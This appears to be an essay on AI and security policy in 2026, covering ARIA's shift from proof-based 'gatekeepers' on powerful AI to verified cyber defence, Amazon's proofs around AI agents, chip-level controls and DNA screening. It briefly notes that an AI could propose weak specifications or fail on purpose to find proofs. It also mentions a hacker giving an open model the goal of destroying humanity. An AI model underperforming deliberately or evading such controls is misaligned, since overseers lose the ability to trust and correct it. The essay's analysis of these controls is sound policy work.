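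Whether the restriction is worth these drawbacks depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described Mythos Preview in April as extremely capable, but by June Schneier flatly denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that public models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The gap may be larger in building attacks. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice.

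This suggests restricting the ability to build attacks more tightly than the ability to find and repair flaws. The two overlap, because maintainers often want a working demonstration before they believe a report. Still, a small software maker could benefit greatly from a tool that located a flaw, showed that it crashed the program and proposed a repair, even if the tool wouldn't turn the crash into a break-in.

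## AI-written proofs and the change of course at Britain's ARIA, 2024–2026

ARIA wants to use AI to write proofs that rule out flaws in software, rather than to find them one at a time. Its £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with a different aim, to put powerful AI behind a verified gate.

### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a verified system that lets an AI's output or action through only if it comes with an adequate safety guarantee. In the earlier waterworks example, the gatekeeper would keep the valve shut until it had checked a proof that the pressure and chlorine would stay within their limits. The design closely follows Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework that Dalrymple, the program's first director, and other researchers published the same year.

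As ARIA now describes it, the original plan was for research teams to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Their success would then help build political agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

ARIA divided the work into three parts. The first was to build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, the second to train AI to use those tools, and the third to try out the results in fields such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit with strong governance and security to do the AI training, and it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).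 One project, led by the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

### Why ARIA gave up on it

In November 2025 ARIA canceled the £18 million track shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the skills ARIA was about to pay for. He told colleagues they would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

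ARIA's decision to move the money to the tools was good by the standard of differential technological development. A funder changes the order of inventions only by paying for work that wouldn't otherwise happen in time, and AI companies seemed less likely to build the tools on their own.

In a new program thesis in May 2026, ARIA gave two reasons for its change of course. Progress had become faster, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get the same AI without one. If one company sells a model that will plan an attack for anybody who asks, a gatekeeper on another company's model won't prevent the attack.

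In another update, ARIA went further and said that events had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That seems too strong, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic expected other companies to catch up within a year or so, and withholding a model may only delay the problem.

ARIA decided to concentrate on "societal resilience" instead. The gatekeeper would have kept people from using AI in dangerous ways, while the new program hardens the systems that a dangerous AI, or somebody using one, would attack. ARIA can do this without a treaty, but it gives up the gatekeeper's main attraction, which was the chance to stop an AI from doing harm that hardened systems wouldn't prevent.

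Dalrymple became the program's technical adviser in 2026, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before it began, took over as director. ARIA let the existing application projects finish, but dropped a planned second round on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity.

### The debt to HACMS

The new direction's acknowledged sources are in software verification and the work on provably safe AI, although a program to make society harder to attack looks a lot like d/acc. In the November interview, Dalrymple credited DARPA's HACMS program with proving that verified software could be made "meaningfully secure", and he pointed out that Kathleen Fisher, who had led it, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. The May thesis also cites the HACMS paper, along with the original papers on seL4 and CompCert. Its reading list of 17 works includes *Towards Guaranteed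 Safe AI* but nothing by Bostrom or Buterin.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a device that controls what passes between a protected network and the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their data over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. A verified firewall at each end could protect such a connection without replacing the equipment behind it. This would partly solve the problem of power stations that can't install a fix for months. A station's old controller would still have its flaws, but an outsider couldn't reach them with a message the firewall was built to reject.

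He also hoped that AI companies would train their next models with ARIA's tools, which the agency plans to give away. A proof checker gives stricter feedback than a set of tests, because a program has to be right in every case to pass. But a model trained this way might become better at reasoning in general, and so perhaps at attacks too. Whether the training favors defense would depend on whether defenders or attackers gained more from it, and how soon.

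### Tools for a fleet of provers

Existing proof software is built for a person editing text files. ARIA wants to replace the files with a shared database designed for many AI agents working at once. An agent could store a theorem only with a proof that the checker accepts, and adding a fact wouldn't require checking the whole database again. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its results later. Suppose one agent raises the limit on a message from 1,000 bytes to 2,000 while another proves that a routine is safe for messages of up to 1,000. An ordinary system for merging files might accept both changes because they affect different lines. ARIA's database would identify the requirement that the two changes together violate.

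Some systems are too complicated for a conventional proof, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. For these ARIA is counting on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but cheap to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls whenever a system is settling down. Let x be the difference between a grid's frequency and the 50 hertz it should have, and suppose a checker has confirmed that, from any difference of up to 0.5 hertz, the controller's next step leaves at most 0.8 times as much. Take

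V(x) = x².

Each step then reduces V to at most 0.64 of its previous value. If the frequency starts within 0.5 hertz of its target, it always stays within that range, and after ten steps it is within about 0.05 hertz. Proving this does not require understanding the neural network or simulating every possible day on the grid.

With one variable, the function is easy to guess. In a real grid, thousands of quantities interact, and some may rise for a while even as the whole system settles, so the function has to combine them into a single value that always falls. ARIA wants AI to search for such functions and a small, trusted program to check them. The guarantee would cover only the grid as modeled, and the model might leave out a fallen tree or a broken sensor.

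As AI takes over writing the proofs, people's work shifts to the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding research on ways to question operators about what they want, show them odd cases that a draft specification would allow, and settle disagreements over how much risk is acceptable. It also wants buyers to be able to confirm that a proof applies to the system they are buying, a concern Dickson raised in objecting to provable safety.

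ARIA doesn't require anyone to trust the AI blindly, but it acknowledges that how much the AI helps will depend on how reliable and well aligned it is. A proof checker can't stop an AI from suggesting a weak specification or failing to find a proof it could have found.

### Is pure cyber defense-favored?

The turn to cybersecurity rests on ARIA's claim that pure cyber, the part of computer security that consists of sending bits through wires, is fundamentally favorable to defenders. In its call for proposals, ARIA argues for this roughly as follows:

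1. An attacker who can only send bits can affect a machine only through the code that receives them and the hardware that runs it.
2. The places he can attack are therefore limited, and engineers could in principle describe all of them.
3. He succeeds by finding an input that drives the system into a state its designers didn't intend.
4. If engineers specify every permitted behavior and prove that the system never leaves those bounds, no such input exists.

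The argument holds for an attacker who needs the system to break its specification. But a specification can differ from what its designers intended, as in the memory check that used the machine's own addition, and an input may then do harm without violating anything the engineers proved. An attacker can also send millions of valid requests until a server cannot handle anyone else's. Engineers can write rules against this too, but only if they anticipate it.

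The proofs must eventually cover compilers and processors too, because ARIA expects AI to make attacks on them easier. In many cases nobody has yet written the necessary specification. Documents hundreds of pages long describe a processor's instructions in ordinary prose, and people discover the ambiguities when two chips behave differently.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that a perfect defense is possible. The offense-defense balance depends on what the defense costs, and a kernel that takes decades of skilled labor to verify is too expensive to be worthwhile for most defenders. ARIA's claim that defenders have the advantage is therefore a prediction that AI will make proofs cheap.

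ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks is pure cyber. The rest comes from attacks that ARIA excludes, such as tricking employees and tampering with suppliers. The European Commission estimated the total cost at £5 trillion in 2020, twice the figure for 2015, and ARIA projects £10 trillion for 2025 if that growth continued. The pure-cyber share would then be £3–4 trillion a year. ARIA more cautiously values a complete solution at £1 trillion or more a year.

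The share is uncertain because ARIA takes it from two industry reports on security breaches, and the share of breaches may differ from the share of the cost. Attackers would also adapt. If verified software blocked the attacks that cause 35% of the damage, but half of those attacks succeeded anyway by tricking an employee, total damage would fall by only 17.5%. ARIA replies that defenders who no longer had to worry about software flaws could concentrate on other weaknesses, which would make those attacks harder too.

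### The 2026 competition

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" of builders roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team £2–3 million. A typical blue team would have two to four people and could spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. It would build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team would attack it for a week, and the last week would go to reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

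Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, compared the effort to the work before the year 2000, when programmers corrected old software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few serious failures followed. She conceded that this time nobody knows the date. It may matter more that the programmers of the 1990s knew what kind of mistake to look for, while a team that verifies software must work out what each program should do.

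ARIA's example targets show how much there is to work out. One is the part of a private network that decides which devices may connect to which others. The network uses WireGuard, which encrypts the traffic between them. A team would have to prove that each device can learn about and reach only the machines it is allowed to, and that this remains true as administrators add devices, replace keys and withdraw permissions. The proof would assume that the encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities can be trusted, so an intruder with a properly issued identity would still get in.

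Another target is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The assumed attacker has no password but can send any bytes. At a minimum, the team would verify the code that reads incoming packets, sets up the connection and checks who is logging in. The team's ultimate goal would be a server program that could directly replace those in use. ARIA judges teams partly on whether they have a realistic plan for getting their work adopted. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If they have taken no steps toward putting the software to use within a year of finishing, ARIA can require them to release it or give the commercial rights to someone else.

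The red team has one week per cycle to attack the work of several blue teams, while its predecessors in HACMS had six weeks for each assessment. It can, however, spend the six weeks before the attack watching the blue teams build and preparing. Surviving one such week would be fairly weak evidence that a component is secure, but surviving repeated cycles as the attackers' AI improves would be more convincing.

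By October 2026 ARIA had chosen eight projects, more than it had planned, and it later put their total funding at £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first cycle was due to start on September 1 and would have ended in late October, so even a team that started on time had completed only one cycle by early December. The program runs until the end of November 2027. More teams may join, since ARIA now reviews applications every quarter. It was due to notify applicants in the autumn round on November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice from a British network for innovative companies.

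### How much faster must proofs become?

The eight-week cycle implies that verification will be much faster than it was for seL4. ARIA says verifying seL4's 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or about 344 lines per person-year. At that rate, four people working for six weeks (0.46 person-years) would verify about 160 lines. To finish a component of 10,000 lines in one cycle, they would have to work about 63 times as fast.

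Comparing the blue teams with the seL4 team somewhat overstates the difficulty. The seL4 team had to build many of its own tools, and it expected a second kernel to take only eight person-years, which would reduce the required speed-up to about 19 times. A blue team could also work on the same component for all of the roughly seven cycles that fit into the program, in which case it would need to be nine times as fast as the seL4 team was. It could also limit its proofs to the properties that matter most for security, as the HACMS researchers did.

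AI is increasing the amount of code that needs a proof. ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying that much code at the rate achieved for seL4 would take more than 46 person-years.

ARIA's main evidence that AI can close the gap is a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. It tests what they call vericoding, in which an AI receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models with no special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (used to verify Rust programs) and 27% in Lean.

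These are impressive results for work that few people can do at all, but they would not by themselves give ARIA the speed it needs. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly, and people must do the remaining fraction h by hand at the old rate. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1/h.

If AI completes 82% of the work, people do 18% and the speed-up, S, is 5.6. If it completes 27%, S is 1.4. A speed-up of 63 would require people to do less than 1.6% of the work. The real speed-up may be lower than these figures suggest, because the tasks that AI fails are probably harder than average. But the scores are from 2025, and models have improved since. People can also break a failed task into easier ones and let the AI try again.

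The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes a real system hard to verify. Each task comes with its specification, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an AI can find out what a water company needs its software to do. The tasks are also separate, whereas most of the work on seL4 went into showing that no operation broke what the others relied on. Ammann points to a larger example, lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified. The flaws found in the later attack on lean-zip were in code that the proofs didn't cover, which is a good reason for ARIA to pay for a red team as well.

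### Amazon puts proofs around AI agents

Some companies already use mathematical proof in everyday security. For a decade, Amazon's cloud business has verified its own systems with automated reasoning, in which a program works out the logical consequences of a set of rules. Knight (2026) reports in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* that in December 2026 the business was promoting Greenlight, a new service that applies the same technique to customers' AI agents.

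Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, told an interviewer that customers mostly want to know whether anybody can get at their data. He said this sounds simple but is "actually really hard" to prove in a large system. For example, a company might let its bookkeeping agent read invoices, let everyone in the accounts group read salaries, and let the agent add itself to any group at the end of the month. No single rule gives the agent access to salaries, but the last two together do. An administrator who reviews hundreds of rules one at a time could easily miss this. A reasoning program can search for any permitted sequence of steps that ends with the agent reading a salary, or prove that none exists.

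Amazon's experience is better evidence for the value of proofs in general than for AI-written ones, because the company began using automated reasoning long before AI models could write proofs for large programs. The rules are also much simpler than an operating system. The description of Greenlight comes from Amazon, which sells it, so it shows that Amazon expects customers to pay for such guarantees, but not how well they work.

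Greenlight nevertheless resembles a small gatekeeper, since it sets firm limits on what an AI agent may do. Companies don't need an international agreement before they adopt it, because each has its own reasons to keep its agents away from its payroll. But it protects a company only from agents the company has chosen to restrict. Criminals will run agents without such limits, and the company's other software will still have to withstand those agents.

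## Can hardened systems take the place of surveillance?

Amazon's customers can choose whether to use Greenlight, but some advocates of defensive technology have proposed controls that would apply to everyone, including people who object. Such controls could bring back the surveillance that hardening should make unnecessary, so it matters whether they monitor people or only chips, programs and DNA orders.

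### Chips that run only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro propose the broadest of these controls. Everyone who provides sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it runs only code that comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. They compare this with drug approval, where companies can't sell a new drug until they have satisfied government experts. Under their proposal, the hardware would enforce the rule automatically, without waiting for an inspector or a court.

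They want the rule built into the hardware because nobody can recall a model once it is public. When Meta gave researchers access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week. An anonymous hacker gave another open model the goal of destroying humanity. Such a model does nothing until somebody runs it, and under the mandate no powerful chip would run it without a proof.

A chip can check a proof without reporting to anyone, so a mandate that chips run only programs proven safe needs no record of what people say or do. The mandate is still a severe restriction, because it blocks harmless programs that nobody has managed to prove safe and lets whoever writes the standards decide what everyone else may compute. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize part of this danger and warn that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures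 its own government.

Older chips, and chips from countries outside the agreement, would still run any program. Closing that gap would require inspecting factories and data centers, but not homes, as long as dangerous programs need more computing power than a home computer has.

### Buterin's pause button

That condition may not hold for long. Buterin expects that laptops will probably be able to do in five years whatever supercomputers can do today. He therefore proposed a control that would only gain time. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment.

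Industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component that stops them unless they receive three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A set of signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending it to laptops.

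Buterin's rule of thumb suggests how long this would delay developers. Suppose a supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as a laptop. If a task moves from one to the other in five years, the computing power it requires falls tenfold each year, relative to what a given machine provides. Cutting the supply of computing power by 90% would then set developers back about one year, and cutting it by 99% about two. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

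Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start and hard to evade, because any one body can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign, and a company that wanted to keep its chips running would have to persuade all three. It also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body failed to sign one week in 1,000 by mistake, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown in a year would be 14.5%. A signer could also threaten to withhold its signature to get something unrelated. These powers are serious, but they don't let the signers read anybody's messages.

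### Making owners pay for hijacked machines

Buterin would try legal liability before a pause. He favors holding users liable for harm they do with AI, but also the companies that offer or develop it, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners or operators of any equipment liable if an AI takes it over while doing catastrophic harm, which would give every factory and laboratory a reason to harden its machines.

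Suppose that securing a factory's robots costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $100 million disaster by one percentage point. The work prevents $1 million of expected harm, but without liability the owner may gain nothing from it. If the owner is liable for the full damage, its expected saving is five times the cost. But if it has only $10 million to lose, its expected saving is $100,000, which is less than the cost, and it will still leave the robots unprotected. Compulsory insurance might solve this, since the insurer would have to cover the full $100 million and could charge careless owners more.

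Liability is the least intrusive of these controls because courts examine only what has already happened. That also makes it weakest against a catastrophe that no court or insurer would survive. It also misses militaries, which governments tend to exempt from safety rules and which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

### FlexHEG chips

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, has tried to design a control that an authority could not turn into a tool for spying. His flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled governance) chips rely on the standard distinction in computer security between confidentiality (nobody else can read your data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (nobody can stop you from using your machine). A chip's owner would keep confidentiality and integrity whatever updates the authority sent. The authority could limit only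 availability, by forbidding certain computations under rules it had disclosed.

A secure processor inside the chip would check each program against the current rules before letting it run. It could receive new rules about every ten minutes over a connection that only carries data in. It could also confirm its location from signed satellite broadcasts without revealing it. If someone tried to cut the chip open, sensors would trigger fuses that destroyed its keys and left it useless.

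The rules could require a data center to test any large model trained on biological sequences and to keep the finished model encrypted until it passed. Governments could also cap the number of advanced AI agents in the world by issuing, say, 50,000 tradable licenses to run them.

Bostrom's freedom tag sends recordings of its wearer to the authorities, while this chip only receives instructions. But someone who captured the authority that issues those instructions could use the ten-minute updates to shut down a rival company or a whole country's data centers. Dalrymple would require a quorum to approve changes and would let it permanently ban some kinds of future rules. Those safeguards help only if the first quorum uses them before anyone hostile gains control.

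Nobody has shown that the hardware can withstand tampering by a determined owner. Dalrymple divides the design into six problems and says not all of them are completely solved. He is much less sure about stopping physical attacks than about securing software. An attacker who found a way into one chip might be able to break into every chip of the same model.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a supplier or make it on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. This restricts the supply of a weapon's ingredients, but it is also a form of surveillance, though only when people place an order.

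On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening rules with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and keep records for at least eight years. Their benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. Screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose up to five years of federal funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

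The policy exempts private laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, which worries the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 (2026) quotes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such legislation, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge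 the Senate bill with one from the House and pass the combined bill.

Screening coverage is much lower worldwide. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). British guidance is voluntary, and the European Union expects to adopt a mandatory rule in 2027, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). China and India have no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers screen anyway. American customers make 30–40% of the world's purchases, so Mehta and Hopkins hope foreign suppliers will screen to keep those customers.

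Suppliers that screen orders can still miss a dangerous one. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which most suppliers, including nearly all the members of an industry group committed to screening, shipped material to a fictitious customer they should have questioned. AI may make detection harder. Most screening systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, and The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* warns that AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its dangerous function.

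By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63% chance that at least one filled the order and a 98% chance that at least one detected him. Screening at this level would therefore be more useful for alerting the police than for denying him the DNA, and it would protect the public only if the police acted on the report in time.

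### How far each control is from policing

Bostrom's preventive policing would require surveillance of nearly everyone. The other controls require far less surveillance, but several of them also need nearly complete coverage.

| Control | What it observes | Who decides | Coverage needed | Cost of one failure | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing | Almost everything people do | Police and governments | Nearly everyone | Up to a global catastrophe | Permanent tyranny |
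| Hardware mandate | Programs and their proofs | Authors of the standards | Nearly all powerful chips | A dangerous AI may run | Blocking rivals' programs |
| Compute pause | Industrial chips | Three international bodies | 90–99% of computing power | Less time gained, or an accidental shutdown | Blackmail by one signer |
| Liability for hijacked machines | Harm that has already happened | Courts | Most owners of dangerous equipment | One machine helps an attacker | Ruinous claims against owners who took care |
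| FlexHEG | Programs, inside the owner's chip | A quorum | Nearly all powerful chips | A dangerous AI may run | Shutting down rivals |
| DNA screening | Orders and customers | Suppliers and governments | Nearly all suppliers and machines | An attacker gets the DNA | Tracking or excluding legitimate researchers |

The controls on chips and DNA need such wide coverage because an attacker turned away by a careful supplier can order from a competitor. Hardening a target helps even without wide coverage, since a hospital that secures its computers is safer even if no other hospital does. Controls on supply are therefore closer to policing than they look, because both depend on wide coverage, even when the controls collect much less information.

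### Software, weapons and persuasion

Hardening can replace surveillance most plausibly in software, because a correct program rejects an attack no matter who sent it. Verified replacements for the old controllers in power stations will probably take even longer to install than ordinary repairs. Even once they are installed, verification could prevent at most the 30–40% of losses that ARIA attributes to purely technical attacks. Companies will still have to watch for intruders who trick an employee, but they can do this on their own networks without putting cameras in anyone's home.

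Nobody knows how to harden a city against a nuclear explosion. Engineers can harden the launch controls, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, but only if the governments that own the weapons agree. The main protection against a terrorist's bomb is the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Guards and inspectors can watch the plants that make these materials instead of watching the whole population, but this would not stop the "easy nukes" that Bostrom imagines, which need no scarce materials. It also does nothing about states that already have nuclear weapons. Protection from those states would depend on deterrence and diplomacy even if every civilian wore one of Bostrom's surveillance devices, which he calls freedom tags.

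Persuasion is hard to protect against because it is hard to decide what counts as manipulation. Tegmark and Omohundro want online accounts to require proof that the user is human, which might keep out armies of bots. Platforms could introduce this within a few years, using zero-knowledge proofs to keep names private. But it wouldn't stop a real person from repeating what a manipulative AI had told them. Surveillance is no better suited to the task, because an officer who listened to every conversation would still have to decide which arguments were manipulation. Giving officials that power could do more damage than the manipulation itself.

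### Cleaning the air

Replacing surveillance with hardening is more difficult for engineered disease, because hardening must protect people's bodies as well as their machines. Filters remove germs from the air that passes through them. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which inactivates germs but barely penetrates human skin, so the lamps could stay on in occupied rooms. Both would protect everyone in a room without identifying who was infected.

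Buterin describes how this might work in an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filters and ventilation have already greatly reduced transmission. About 60% of people also put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus, and stay home if they test positive. Each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average, and the disease disappears within two months. The scenario still involves a lot of monitoring, but it covers air, sewage and public social media posts, and cryptography protects people who share data from their devices. If the cryptography works, this is much less intrusive than a freedom tag.

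A filter or lamp should be judged by how many infections it prevents in ordinary buildings, where people may sit close together and then infect one another at home. Only trials that count infections can measure this. A story isn't evidence of it, and neither is a laboratory test that counts only surviving germs. Even a successful trial with influenza would leave some doubt about an engineered germ.

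A simple model shows what clean air would have to achieve. Let R be the number of people each patient infects without protection, s the share of infections that happen through indoor air, c the share of those that occur in buildings with clean air, and e the fraction that clean air prevents there. The new number is

R′ = R(1 − s × c × e).

Suppose R is 3, s is 90%, and e is 75%, matching Buterin's estimate that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold. If every building has clean air, R′ is 0.98 and the outbreak slowly dies out. If only half the infections that spread through indoor air would have happened in protected buildings, R′ is 1.99 and the outbreak keeps growing.

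Even partial protection would give officials much more time to trace the disease and make a vaccine, though. One original case would lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection without clean air, but only about 960 with half coverage.

Installation could be slow. If owners replaced their ventilation every 20 years and fitted the equipment only then, half of all buildings would have it after ten years. Governments could move faster by starting with hospitals, schools and public transport.

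Clean air would do little against a germ that spreads through food, water or insects. Gronvall recommends spending more on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. Neither requires watching would-be attackers, but a vaccine for a new germ may arrive after many people have died.

### How much policing would remain

The case for keeping some surveillance is strongest for biological attacks. If Bostrom's 8,000 determined attackers each tried to release a germ that could cause a global catastrophe, the police would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 800,000 to keep the overall risk to 1%.

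Suppose that DNA screening and similar controls keep 99% of these people from getting a working germ, and that clean air and vaccines contain 90% of the releases. Only one attempt in 1,000 would then cause a catastrophe, but 8,000 attempts would still cause eight on average, so the police would have to stop all but one attempt in 800. They could miss a thousand times as many attempts as they could without hardening, but their job would still be extremely difficult.

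The calculation also assumes that the protections fail independently. That assumption would be wrong if attackers chose a germ that doesn't spread through the air, because cleaning the air would fail to contain any of their releases.

Some people who work on biological defense already see a growing need for the police. Joshua and colleagues call ways to report signs of misuse to the police an "increasingly crucial complement" to refusing customers' orders. They admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped. They have also started a program to secure other parts of the supply chain, such as automated laboratories and live pathogens. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines.

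Opponents of mass surveillance can reply that the answer depends heavily on the number of attackers. With 80 attackers instead of 8,000, the police could let through one attempt in eight. With eight attackers, hardening alone would keep the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Nobody knows the true number, and many people who would like to kill millions couldn't carry out the laboratory work. AI might help them do it, which is a reason to restrict dangerous help from AI as well as to harden targets.

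Even where policing is needed, it doesn't require watching everyone. A flagged order gives investigators a particular suspect, and they can ask a judge for a warrant to search his laboratory. Inspectors can visit chip factories and uranium plants without recording private conversations. Targeted policing works as long as the attacker has to pass a point where somebody can notice him, such as a supplier or a guarded store of material.

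Hardening would fail against a weapon like easy nukes, and if one appeared, Bostrom's argument for pervasive surveillance would be hard to answer. But the surveillance would also have gaps, because the governments running it would probably exempt their militaries, as they do with other safety rules. Freedom tags on every citizen would not stop a secret weapons program run by the government that monitors the tags.
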